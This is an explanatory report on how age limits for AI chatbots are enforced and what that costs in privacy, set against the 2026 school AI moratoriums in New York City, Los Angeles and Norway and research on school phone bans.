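# Age checks and privacy when children's use of AI is restricted

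## How an age limit on AI is enforced, and why it can reach adults

An age limit on artificial intelligence lets adults use a chatbot, or some feature of one, and either keeps children out or gives them a restricted version. New York City's schools set such a limit for their pupils, New York State sets one by law, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applies its own. Whoever enforces the limit has to know how old the user is. Schools record birth dates at enrolment, but the operator of a chatbot that anyone can open on the internet usually doesn't know its users' ages and cannot identify the children without checking the adults as well.

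Suppose a 15-year-old and a 40-year-old each open the same chatbot at home. The company that runs it can't tell their ages from their internet connections. If it must treat under-18s differently, it can give everyone the children's version, withdraw the disputed feature, leave the market, or sort its users by age. In *Identifying Minors Online* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, the Congressional Research Service expects operators to react in roughly these four ways. Sorting lets the 40-year-old keep the full product, but a cautious service restricts anyone whose age it cannot establish. Both users therefore get the children's version by default, although the rule is meant to restrict only the 15-year-old, and the 40-year-old must show a face, a card or a licence to get the full product.

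An institutional restriction is a limit that a school or library applies to its own members, devices and networks. On school laptops, for example, a school can block a chatbot on every pupil's account and leave it open to a 40-year-old teacher who signs in as staff. Neither of them has to show anyone a document, and the chatbot company learns nothing about either one's age. The school's block no longer applies when the pupil uses a phone at home, and the company again can't tell the pupil from the adult.

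### Why people want the limits

Much of the pressure in the United States has come from parents. On 16 September 2025 Megan Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, Florida, told a Senate subcommittee that her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14 after months of intimate exchanges with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Garcia had already sued the company for wrongful death, so this is one side's version of what caused it. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* quotes her asking the senators for "proper age verification" that would keep everyone under 18 away from chatbots, in place of the 12+ rating the app had carried in the app store.

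Another witness, Matthew Raine, described his son Adam, who died at 16. Adam started using ChatGPT for homework help and, according to his father, came to confide in it more than in his family. He did both through the same product and account, which makes it hard to write a rule that prevents the confiding but allows the homework help. A mother who testified as Jane Doe said her son got past the screen-time limits and parental controls she had set. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's media nonprofit, asked Congress to require age assurance and to limit access to AI companions for under-18s. An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend, partner or confidant, though legal definitions vary.

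An age limit on AI would affect many teenagers. Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns* reports that in the latest Pew Research Center survey, of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, 64% had used a chatbot and more than one in four used one daily. Most of that use is mundane. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 57% had used chatbots to search for information and 54% for help with schoolwork. In the full report, *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 16% said they had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

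Torney had told the senators that three in four teenagers had used AI companions, a higher share than Pew found a few weeks later for chatbots of any kind. Both figures can be right only if the two surveys sampled teenagers differently or defined their terms differently, and "companion" can be defined broadly or narrowly.

Teachers and school boards worry more about learning. CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, written for California school boards, cites Pew data showing that one teenager in ten does all or most schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and another 21% do some of it that way. Those figures don't measure how much anyone learns. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported a link between how children use chatbots and their mental health, but this may be partly because anxious teenagers are more likely to turn to chatbots.

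### Four ways to establish an age

Age assurance covers any method of deciding whether a user is above or below a given age. American officials often call all these methods "age verification", which causes confusion because verification in the narrow sense is only one of them, and the most demanding.

Self-declaration means that the user, or a parent, states an age and nobody checks it, usually through a birth-date box on a sign-up page. It costs almost nothing and every user can complete it, including children who lie. In their framework for age assurance, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the international standards bodies ISO and IEC class any system that relies only on a stated age as ineffective for granting access to age-restricted services.

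Age estimation guesses a user's age from features that change with age. Software estimates it from a selfie, or a company analyses what the user writes and when. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US standards agency NIST tested six facial systems and found that on average they placed people within a range of 3.1 years. That is accurate enough to show that a 40-year-old is over the age limit, but not to judge reliably anyone close to it. Some studies suggest such systems struggle to tell a 13-year-old from a 14-year-old, and makeup, glasses and facial expression can change the estimate.

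Age inference works out whether someone is likely to be an adult from some other record. If only adults can hold a credit card, for example, a person who can authorise a payment on one is probably an adult. The person doesn't have to share their face or birth date, but the method rejects adults without a card and accepts a teenager who has borrowed a parent's.

Age verification confirms an age against an authoritative record, typically a passport or driving licence. It is the most reliable method for people who have these documents, but many do not. About 71% of people living in the United States had a driving licence in 2024, and at most 54% of citizens have a valid passport. More than 90% of people aged 35 to 79 have a licence, but only about 60% of 18-year-olds do, so the youngest adults are the least able to prove their age. Face estimation also works worst for them. Transformer cites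 a University of Maryland estimate that 2.6 million Americans have no government ID at all.

Services can use the methods in sequence, for instance by estimating age from a person's face first and checking ID only if the result is unclear. *Age Assurance Online* (2026), from KGI, an institute at Georgetown University, recommends a combination of this kind because every existing signal has problems with accuracy or availability.

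### The privacy law that let companies avoid asking

For years American companies could set a minimum age without checking users' ages because of how the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed by Congress in 1998, works. A commercial service aimed at children under 13 must get a parent's verifiable consent before it collects a child's personal information, which includes names, photos, voice recordings and persistent identifiers such as the number in a cookie. A service for a general audience has the same duty only when it has actual knowledge that a particular user is under 13. Many social media services avoided this duty by barring under-13s in their terms, which is why 13 became the usual minimum age.

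The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the law, explains when an operator knows that a user is a child. An operator has actual knowledge if a user enters a birth year that makes them 11, and an answer about school grade can also provide it. An operator that never asks has no duty to find out a user's age. If it does ask, in a neutral way, FTC staff guidance allows it to rely on the answer "even if that age information is not accurate". So if a ten-year-old enters a false birth year, the operator does not legally know that the user is a child, unless a parent writes in or it learns the truth some other way.

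Transformer describes this as a loophole that lets a company accept a ticked box. FTC staff set the bar slightly higher. Under their guidance, a box marked "I am over 12 years old" does not count as a neutral screen, and neither does a menu that offers only birth years for ages 13 and over. A field where users can freely enter their month and year of birth does count, though a ten-year-old can still pass it by entering a birth year three years too early.

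The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, found that 36% of US nine-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one. The survey covered 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Some of those children may have used a parent's account, which no check at sign-up would catch. Even among services built for children, only two in 50 systematically checked age when a user created an account, according to OECD research cited by BSI, the British standards body.

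COPPA also made it legally risky for companies to check ages. Scanning a child's face collects the child's personal information, so a company could break the law while checking whether it applied. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Juggle Verifying Kids' Ages With Privacy Restrictions* (2026) described firms caught between that risk and the age verification laws of more than 25 states. The FTC eased the conflict in February 2026 with a *COPPA* enforcement policy statement. The agency will not pursue a general-audience or mixed-audience service for collecting data without parental consent if the service uses the data only to determine age, secures it, deletes it promptly and meets several other conditions. However, the FTC can withdraw the statement, and states can enforce COPPA too. Companies also still have a reason to hesitate, because learning that a user is 11 gives them actual knowledge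 that the user is a child, which triggers every duty under COPPA.

None of this applies to the 15-year-old, because COPPA covers only children under 13. The newer limits on chatbots mostly concern teenagers, and no federal statute explicitly required websites to determine users' ages when the Congressional Research Service updated its briefing in July 2026. The Senate passed a bill in March that would extend COPPA to teenagers and change the knowledge standard, and the House passed its own package in June. A Senate panel advanced another child safety bill in August, but Kimery (2026), in *US Senate panel advances online child safety bill*, judged its future uncertain because of differences with the House. Some of these bills state that they do not require age checks. The Congressional Research Service expects that operators might sort users by age anyway, since a company that must treat minors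 differently needs some way to identify them.

### Five questions to ask of any age limit

Age limits that sound alike can affect people very differently, depending on whose age is checked, who learns what about the user, what information they keep, which uses by children the limit covers, and what happens when a check is wrong.

School laptops and public chatbots differ most in whose age is checked. Some services fall between the two and check only users whose age they doubt, but identifying those users may require monitoring everyone. This worries critics more than any single method does. An analysis in Lawfare calls the current methods "unacceptably invasive and troublingly insecure", and an overview by Simon (2026) lists reduced privacy and anonymity for all users among the main side effects, along with discrimination and exclusion.

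How much an age check reveals depends on who performs it. A chatbot company that reads a driving licence itself also gets a name, an address and an exact birth date, when it only needs to know whether the user is old enough. ISO and IEC therefore describe an arrangement in which a separate provider examines the evidence and passes on only the answer, and they stress that establishing someone's age need not mean establishing their identity. But Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Transformer that every form of age verification invades privacy. Much of this disagreement is about whether the provider can be trusted and what it keeps. A provider that lets people reuse a result may require an account, and if two websites receive the same identifier with that result, they can tell it belongs to the same person.

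An age limit's effect depends on where it applies, which uses it covers, and who is using the device. A school rule may not apply once a pupil goes home. A rule against AI companions may still allow chatbots for homework help, while a rule against all chatbots covers both. An age check establishes one person's age at one moment, so a 15-year-old on a family tablet may get access because a 40-year-old passed the check earlier.

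An age check can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. If a chatbot has ten million users, one in ten of them a minor, and its check is right 95% of the time for both groups, it misses 50,000 minors and wrongly restricts 450,000 adults. Those adults make up nearly a third of everyone on the children's version. Making the check stricter to catch more minors generally restricts more adults too. A wrongly restricted adult usually has to provide stronger proof of age to regain full access, often an ID that a lighter check would have let them avoid showing.

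## School bans on AI in New York City, Los Angeles and Norway

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States, New York City and Los Angeles, each restricted their pupils' use of generative AI. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other content in response to a prompt, including ChatGPT and most other chatbots. Norway had introduced national rules in late August, at the start of its school year. In all three places the limit depends on a pupil's grade, or simply on being a pupil. Schools already have both on file, so they don't have to ask anyone's age.

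### New York City's one-year moratorium

Eight days before term began, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced that New York City pupils up to grade 8 may not use "student-facing" generative AI in school during the 2026–27 school year. The term means AI that the pupil operates, such as a chatbot or a tutoring program that answers prompts. The ban starts with 2-K, the city's classes for two-year-olds, and most pupils in grade 8 are 13. It covers nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The policy page for families, New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, limits the ban to generative AI, so schools can still use a program that only looks for patterns in a child's test answers.

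The city bars companion chatbots in every grade. Its announcement doesn't define the term, so it's unclear how a school should treat a general-purpose chatbot that a pupil uses as a friend. This matters mainly in high school, because pupils below grade 9 aren't allowed to use chatbots of any kind.

High schools have more room. Every pupil must complete two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its biases and its risks. Pupils in career courses such as coding or robotics may use the AI tools that the course needs, with a teacher supervising. A further group of at most 50,000, which Chalkbeat (2026) puts at roughly 17% of the city's high school pupils, can join one of five pilots. A school may run them in no more than five classes, a trained teacher must be in charge, and no pupil may take part in more than one. The Mayor's Office and the school system set these limits:

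| Tool | Subject | What pupils do with it | Limit per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quill | English | Read closely and back up claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Maths | Get step-by-step coaching and explain their reasoning | 20 minutes a week, never for homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Teacher's choice | Practise on texts or videos the teacher picked | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
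| Playlab | Several | Use an app built for one assignment and look for bias in its output | Two assignments per marking period |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Several | Develop an AI project for a local problem over a semester | One class period a week |

Even the heaviest of these involves about an hour a week of classroom work on a task the teacher sets. Teenagers usually use chatbots for longer, outside class and for purposes they choose themselves.

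The moratorium also allows assistive technology. If a disabled pupil's education plan calls for a tool, the city must legally provide it, whatever its AI policy. Mamdani's education adviser gave as examples eye-tracking technology for pupils with cerebral palsy and an app the Education Department created to help pupils who are learning English talk to their teachers. Computer-based reading and maths assessments that the city requires are exempt too. A school can grant these exceptions easily because it already knows who has a disability plan and who is learning English. A chatbot company making the same exceptions would have to ask its users for information far more sensitive than their age.

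Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, translate materials and draft messages to families if the tool has passed the city's privacy and security review. They may not use it to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide a pupil's placement, promotion or graduation. The city reserves counselling and crisis support for qualified staff.

The policy replaced a looser draft that the city proposed in March, a traffic-light scheme that put almost all pupil use in the yellow category and left the decision to individual teachers. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that Samuels withdrew the draft after a backlash and admitted it "missed the mark". The September version still has critics on both sides. The AIM Coalition, a group of teachers, parents and pupils that wants a two-year moratorium in all grades, objects to the pilots. Richard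 Buery, a former deputy mayor who runs the Robin Hood Foundation, called a ban through middle school the wrong decision because educators already use these tools to give pupils faster feedback.

### Los Angeles and Norway

Los Angeles restricts AI use for all of its roughly 378,000 pupils, up to the final year of high school. District officials disclosed the change at the first meeting of a committee on generative AI, surprising school board members and parents, some of whom had come to ask for a ban. The block applies to laptops and tablets that the district issues, according to The LA Local's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026), and it stays in place while the committee prepares recommendations, due by the end of the school year.

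The district had previously let pupils use approved AI tools if they were at least 13, had taken a course in digital citizenship and had reviewed its responsible-use policy, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive. Consumer chatbots set similar age limits, but the district could check a pupil's age in its own records.

Norway's rules are national and have three tiers. According to The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*, pupils in grades 1 to 7, aged about 6 to 13, generally may not use AI. Lower secondary pupils, aged 14 to 16, may use it cautiously under supervision, and older pupils learn how to use it well. Norwegian pupils therefore come out of the ban about a year earlier than pupils in New York, and the middle tier resembles New York's pilots without the cap on numbers. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said the rules were needed so that children learn reading, writing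 and mathematics, and he linked a fall in learning results since about 2015 partly to smartphones and screens.

Governments disagree about AI in schools. The United Arab Emirates has made AI a required subject from kindergarten, and Germany's conference of education ministers has called a ban "unrealistic and untenable". In the United States, the federal Department of Education told schools in August that limits on devices are a local decision. More cities may choose limits. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) reports that candidates for Chicago's school board are signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium.

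### The ChatGPT blocks of 2022–23

Both American districts had blocked ChatGPT before. Los Angeles did so in December 2022, a few weeks after its release, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland followed. By May 2023 New York's chancellor at the time, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" the chatbot, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent said the district was looking at a more permissive policy.

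Those early blocks targeted a single website that pupils visited on purpose. By 2026 AI features had spread into the search engine, the reading curriculum and the slide software, which makes a ban much harder to carry out. A ban may also be harder to reverse. Mills Rodrigo describes growing coalitions of parents, teachers and pupils in both cities, and expects organised opposition if either district relents again.

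### How a school enforces the ban

Schools enforce the bans first through pupils' accounts. A school creates an account for each pupil from the enrolment record, groups the accounts by school and grade, and puts teachers' accounts in a separate group. Administrators can then turn a service on for one group and leave it off for another, so a teacher can have a chatbot that pupils in the same classroom don't. Google, whose software dominates American classrooms, now keeps its AI tools off for all school pupils' accounts "until school administrators explicitly turn them on", according to a company statement quoted in ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026).

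The second control is the device. A district that owns and centrally manages a laptop decides which apps it runs and which settings pupils can change. This matters in New York because Gemini, Google's chatbot, came pre-loaded on many pupils' Chromebooks, cheap laptops built around Google's browser. Officials told advocates they would shut Gemini off, though the mayor's adviser did not answer directly when Chalkbeat asked about this.

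Schools can also use a web filter, which sorts websites into categories and blocks a whole category at once. Los Angeles blocks the AI category with a filter from a company called Lightspeed, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). The block also applies on a personal device, such as a family computer, when a pupil is signed in to their district profile. If the pupil signs out, the filter no longer applies, and the district has no other rule for personal devices. Such a filter depends on someone putting each new chatbot in the right category. It can also give the school a record of what pupils look up, a privacy problem that long predates AI.

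Filters can't remove AI from a program that a school wants to keep, so New York went to its suppliers. The city said it would disable the AI features of 38 products already under contract and stop using any product whose maker couldn't turn them off. One of the 38 is Amira, a digital reading tutor used in 222 schools.

New York City's purchasing rules are meant to keep new AI out of its schools. After freezing purchases of educational software for nearly two months, the city began requiring its technology, legal and contracts staff to review any request under $25,000, the size of purchase that principals can make directly from a vendor. Each tool must also pass a privacy and security check, and state law requires its maker to sign an agreement on handling pupils' information and explain what data it collects. Schools may not accept free software that would normally cost money, which prevents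 them from getting around the purchasing rules that way.

These controls still miss updates, which can add a chatbot to a program that had no AI when the city approved it. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that Samuels acknowledged to WNYC that schools might already have more AI tools than the 38. He said vendors must tell the city when they change their products, because he didn't want children using AI "without our knowing what is in it and what is being collected." Officials also admitted that they had little hard data on AI use across the city's 1,600 schools, and they declined to release a survey that had asked schools about it.

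Teachers are left to deal with whatever gets past the software. Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow the policy, and officials named no clear way to enforce it. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, objected that school staff would have to work out "after the fact" whether the software they already use is allowed.

### Why no adult outside the school is checked

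These steps involve only pupils and staff, because the school applies the limit only to accounts it created. An adult in Brooklyn who opens ChatGPT at home notices no change, and OpenAI doesn't need to know that the moratorium exists. Chatbot companies also receive less information, because 600,000 children are no longer typing into their tools in class.

The school limits also affect some adults. Los Angeles restricts pupils of any age, so an 18-year-old in the last year of high school has the same block as a 12-year-old. A parent who borrows a child's school laptop has the child's restrictions too. Neither has to prove their age or identity, and both can avoid the limits by using another device.

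Schools can make mistakes too, but these tend to be about software. After more than a month of requests, Chalkbeat obtained New York's list of flagged products and published it on 23 October. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) found that the list included widely used reading and maths curriculums and a chatbot that the Education Department had developed itself. Several companies said their products contained no prohibited AI and that they didn't know why the city had flagged them. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt had already said in September that its elementary reading curriculum had no student-facing AI, although the mayor's adviser had named it as one whose AI would be turned off. The department replied that it was restricting features, not necessarily whole products. A handful of companies have since switched features off and received approval.

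When a public website misjudges an adult's age, the adult has to provide better evidence, such as a passport. Nobody has to hand over identity documents if a school wrongly bars a reading program, though a class may lose the program for some weeks and the vendor has to argue for it. Exceptions for disability matter because pupils who depend on the program can still lose out.

### AI inside search and office software

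Google Search has been the hardest product to deal with. By default, it answers many queries with an AI-written summary and offers a conversational "AI Mode". In August 2026 Common Sense Media warned that no parent, administrator or pupil could turn off the AI in Google Search. In its tests, these features completed all 180 homework assignments and failed in all five categories of severe harm, including by missing signs of suicide risk. PBS, covering the findings, noted that the features don't distinguish between ages under 18, so an eight-year-old gets an answer pitched at the same level as a 17-year-old's.

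Amanda Kordeliski, president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive that many districts had stopped pupils from chatting with the AI summary on school devices. Los Angeles at first told pupils not to interact with the summary. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, calls this an imperfect solution because a child who has seen an answer can't unsee it. The district later reportedly used a third-party app to block the summaries altogether.

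In August, Google angered many parents and educators by switching on Gemini for many of the pupils who use Google Classroom, its platform for setting and collecting schoolwork. On 3 November it reversed that default. Gemini and Google Search are now both off for school pupils until an administrator opts in, and a school that refuses the AI tools also loses the search engine. Google presented the change as giving schools control. Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called it an effort to "hold school districts hostage", according to Merod's *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (2026). Mamdani also criticised the change, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026). In the days after the announcement, Los Angeles said it was reviewing the change, according to Yu's *How will LAUSD respond to Google's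 AI mandate?* (2026).

The dispute shows that a district can know exactly who every user is and still be unable to get the version it wants, because the company decides which features can be turned off. The district can move its pupils to another search engine, or accept Google's AI tools and try to filter them out.

Search is the most visible case, but Klein also lists presentation and design tools such as PowerPoint and Canva, translation apps and programs that read text aloud, some of which now contain generative AI. Victor Lee, a professor of education at Stanford, told her that districts announcing a ban probably mean chatbots and tools that write an essay or solve a maths problem for the pupil. That seems the most workable reading, though it leaves schools to argue over other tools that contain AI. Pupils can also get around a ban on chatbots by using features built into the browser.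 In 2025 a high school English teacher in Los Angeles noticed that pupils who had struggled all semester were suddenly getting top marks. One of them showed him Google Lens, a visual search tool that Google had made easier to open in its Chrome browser (The Markup, 2025).

### What pupils saw in the first weeks

The complaints reported in October were mostly about adults' use of AI. Gould (2026), in *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms*, spoke to pupils who had found AI in their teachers' slides, quizzes and posters and in schoolwide emails, all of which the moratorium appears to permit. Yelani Joseph, a high school junior, described health class slides on pregnancy whose captions were "genuine gibberish". Another junior, Sika Agbkou, said a computer science teacher used AI to write the questions that end each lesson while forbidding pupils to use it. Most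 of the interviewees were activists, so their accounts are little guide to how common this is.

Education officials treat pupils' unauthorised use of AI as plagiarism, with penalties that range from a meeting with parents to suspension. Joseph said many teachers check pupils' work with AI detection software, which is often wrong. Agbkou recalled that a teacher accused her of using AI on an essay two years earlier, and that her father cleared her by showing the teacher the essay's editing history in Google Docs. An adult wrongly restricted by an age check has a similar but larger problem.

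Reactions among pupils and education experts were also mixed in Los Angeles, according to LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026). None of this shows whether pupils in either city now use AI less.

### Phones and use at home

A school's network filter doesn't work on a pupil's phone that is using mobile data. A principal interviewed in Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026) said nearly all his pupils already had Gemini on their smartphones. New York's separate ban on phones during the school day partly closes this gap.

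The ban has little force outside school hours. A school year of 180 days at six and a half hours a day comes to 1,170 hours, about a fifth of a teenager's waking hours in a year, assuming eight hours of sleep a night. New York's new guidance is no more specific than the March draft about pupils who use AI outside school, and Samuels said that schools will need parents' help.

The available surveys don't measure how much chatbot use happens at school and how much happens elsewhere. Pew sorts teenagers' use by purpose. Its schoolwork category is the one a school ban is aimed at, but it includes homework, so it doesn't measure classroom use. New York City's own survey might have shown how much use happens in lessons, but the city has not published it.

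The main objection to school bans as a form of child protection is that they cover only school accounts and school hours. The deaths that parents described to the Senate in 2025 followed long, private exchanges with consumer chatbots, and under a school ban a 14-year-old can still talk to an invented character on a phone at midnight. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in New York, told Mills Rodrigo that high school pupils are "extremely vulnerable" because people lean on chatbots as a free form of therapy, yet New York allows AI in those grades.

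The usual reply is that officials designed these bans mainly to protect learning. Mamdani spoke of children who need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own", and Støre warned that uncritical use of AI makes pupils skip steps in learning. On that view, a classroom rule hasn't failed if it doesn't prevent harm at home, just as a ban on calculators in an arithmetic test hasn't failed because a child owns one.

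That reply is fair but incomplete, because pupils also learn outside school. If the worry is that chatbots do pupils' thinking for them, this is hardest to notice in homework, and some teenagers already do most of their schoolwork with a chatbot. Teachers can respond by moving writing and problem sets into class, which the ban makes more worthwhile because work done there is likely to be the pupil's own.

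The school bans also make children slightly safer outside class, because schools had been supplying chatbots themselves. Common Sense Media found that once a school turns Gemini on, administrators can't stop pupils using it to talk about personal or mental health topics. Pupils who take school Chromebooks home can use it there too. Turning it off on school accounts removes one chatbot they might confide in, both in class and at home, though a child with a phone can easily find another.

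### The evidence on learning

Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, told Klein that AI's effect on pupils is still largely untested. In 2024, Swedish researchers examined the link between AI use and pupils' ability to learn and found both opportunities and risks, according to The Decoder.

That doesn't show whether a program that coaches a pupil through a problem is better than a chatbot that solves it. New York is running its pilots in the hope that it is, since the school system says it looked for tools that leave the thinking to the pupil. Jones defends the moratoriums partly because they give time to work out what a safe product for schools would look like.

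New York's Technology in Schools Coalition, a panel of pupils, parents, teachers, union representatives and experts, is due to report in April 2027 on what should follow the moratorium. That leaves little time for the pilots that might inform its report. They hadn't started by early October, and the school system was still developing what it called a "limited evaluation plan" for them when it published its policy.

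## School phone bans

When Mayor Mamdani announced New York City's moratorium on pupils' use of generative AI, he thanked Governor Kathy Hochul for "helping pave the way" with her efforts to ban phones and social media in schools. At the same press conference, state senator Jabari Brisport said legislators had more than a decade of research on the harms of smartphones when they passed the state's phone ban in 2025, and he welcomed the city's decision not to wait another decade before acting on AI (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026).

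Brisport, a former maths teacher, had already encountered the problem in the late 2010s, when an app called Photomath let pupils photograph a maths problem and get the answer with every step of the working. The Education Department gave teachers no guidance on it. A school that locks phones away also keeps pupils from using Photomath there, without having to decide whether the app counts as AI.

### How schools enforce a phone ban

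By 2026 roughly two-thirds of US states had passed laws limiting pupils' phones, according to *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, a national study of lockable phone pouches (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026). Figlio and Özek (2026) count almost two dozen states with "bell to bell" bans, which cover the whole school day, including lunch and the time between lessons.

Many schools only require pupils to keep their phones out of sight. In a Gallup survey that Allcott's team helped to run in February 2026, 49% of middle and high school pupils said they could carry a phone in a bag or pocket on this condition. A teacher who sees one can take it away for the lesson or the day. Other schools collect phones, in each classroom or centrally, and 16% of pupils said they had to leave theirs in lockers.

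Another 8% had lockable pouches. Pupils put their phones in the fabric pouches on arrival and carry them, magnetically locked, until a magnetic base opens them at the end of the day. The main supplier is Yondr. A rule alone costs almost nothing to introduce, but teachers have to enforce it in every lesson. Pouches shift much of that work to the start of the day, but the school has to pay for them.

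None of these methods requires an age check, because staff need to know only who is a pupil, as with the AI bans. Teachers and visiting parents keep their phones, and neither the phone's maker nor the mobile network learns anything about pupils from the ban.

Families may have to disclose medical information to get an exception to a phone ban. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) describes a large Florida district that lets pupils use a phone to monitor a health condition if the school has medical records documenting it. These records are more sensitive than a birth date, but few families need the exception, and the information stays with the school.

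### Effects during school hours

Phone bans reduce phone use at school. Allcott and colleagues used Yondr's records of 4,607 public schools that had bought its phone pouches. They compared changes at the middle and high schools that adopted pouches between the 2022–23 and 2024–25 school years with changes at similar schools that had not. The test score comparison covered 1,777 schools with pouches and about 40,000 without.

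The researchers couldn't observe pupils' phone use directly, so they bought data on the location signals that phones send through apps. On school premises during school hours, these signals had fallen by roughly 30% by the third year. The data don't separate teachers' phones from pupils', so the fall among pupils was probably larger. In a separate survey, teachers at schools that switched to pouches estimated that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Schools without pouches also reported a fall, of 25 percentage points, probably because many had tightened their own weaker rules. Teachers' satisfaction with their school's phone policy rose from 26% to 75% after the switch to pouches. Pupils in the Gallup survey tended to oppose pouches.

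A rule backed by penalties can also work. In the Florida district, pupils had to keep phones silenced in their bags all day, and phone activity attributed to pupils fell to about a third of its earlier level in the first two months. This doesn't show that bags work better than pouches, which produced an apparently smaller fall, because Figlio and Özek subtracted the signals recorded on days when only teachers were in school, and Allcott's team cleaned its data differently.

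Both studies found that suspensions rose in the first year. The Florida district began to discipline pupils for using phones after a grace period of about a month. All its schools were under the ban, so Figlio and Özek compared the third of schools with the most phone activity beforehand with the third that had the least. By that comparison, the ban raised suspensions by 12% in the first year and in-school suspensions by about 20%. The rise in in-school suspensions was about 30% among Black pupils, while there was no significant effect for white or Hispanic pupils. Most of the increase disappeared in the second year. Pouches raised suspension rates by about 16% in the year a school adopted them, and this increase also faded.

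The effects on learning are small. In Florida, test scores rose by 0.6 percentile points in the second year, or 1.1 points counting only the spring tests, which matter most to schools. In *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans*, Saffer (2026) objects that family income could affect both how much pupils used phones and how a school's scores were already changing. Figlio and Özek found similar trends in the two groups of schools before the ban, and they argue that their method understates the benefit because the comparison schools had the ban too.

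Pouches had almost no average effect on scores. The estimate rules out a gain of more than 0.008 standard deviations, which is tiny by the standards of education research. High schools gained about 0.9 percentile points in maths, similar to the Florida result for older pupils, while middle schools had a smaller loss. Allcott and colleagues found no clear improvement in attendance or in how well pupils said they paid attention. Earlier studies abroad linked phone bans to higher scores in England and Rio de Janeiro but found no difference in Sweden.

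The most encouraging results come from Norway. Abrahamsson (2024), in *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health*, asked middle schools when they had restricted phones and linked their answers to national records on pupils who finished grade 10 between 2010 and 2018. Schools had chosen to restrict phones in different years, so Abrahamsson could compare pupils who had been through a ban with those who hadn't. Girls who spent all of middle school under a ban had overall grades 0.08 standard deviations higher and maths exam results 0.22 standard deviations higher. Boys' grades didn't change, but bullying fell among both girls and boys.

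Grades rose most where schools collected phones before lessons or told pupils not to bring them, and less where pupils only had to silence their phones in class. Pupils evidently find it hard to ignore a phone they can reach, which suggests that how a school enforces a ban matters as much as having one.

### Effects on the rest of the day

A ban that cuts phone use at school could leave a pupil's total use unchanged if the pupil makes up for it at home. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025) measured phone use at school and in total in a survey of 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 secondary schools in England. Twenty of the schools banned recreational phone use all day, and ten allowed some.

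Pupils at the strict schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school hours, and 32 minutes less on social media. Over the whole weekday, the difference in phone time was less than a minute. The margin of error runs from about 29 minutes less to 32 minutes more, so a modest reduction is possible, but a reduction of the full 40 minutes seems unlikely. At weekends, the strict schools' pupils used their phones slightly more, though that could be chance.

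Wellbeing was no better at the strict schools either. On a scale from 14 to 70, their pupils scored about half a point lower after adjustment for differences between the schools. Researchers treat three points as the smallest difference that matters, and the results rule out a benefit of that size. Pupils who spent longer on their phones over the day reported worse wellbeing, as several earlier studies had found, but the school's policy didn't change how much time they spent.

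The English study looked at schools at only one point in time, and schools may have adopted strict rules because their pupils already had problems. Fewer than one in ten of the schools approached took part. Pupils estimated their own phone time because the figures from the phones' built-in counters were unreliable. The strict and lenient schools also had fairly similar rules. Nine of the ten lenient schools limited phones to certain times or places, and 16 of the 20 strict ones only told pupils to keep them switched off in their bags. The other four strict schools each had a tougher rule (lockers, pouches, handing phones in, or no phones on the premises), but four schools are too few to tell whether such rules help.

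In the United States, Saffer studied state bans using a national survey in which parents reported how long their children aged 11 to 17 spent on screens on weekdays. Saffer found no clear sign that bans reduced screen time or improved wellbeing, but only three states had any data from after a ban, which is too little to tell a small effect from none. In another version of the paper, covering ages 14 to 17, Saffer reports that pupils did not make up their lost school screen time after school. If so, their daily total should fall by roughly the time they lose at school, but Goodyear's team saw no such fall, so it remains unclear whether bans reduce total screen time.

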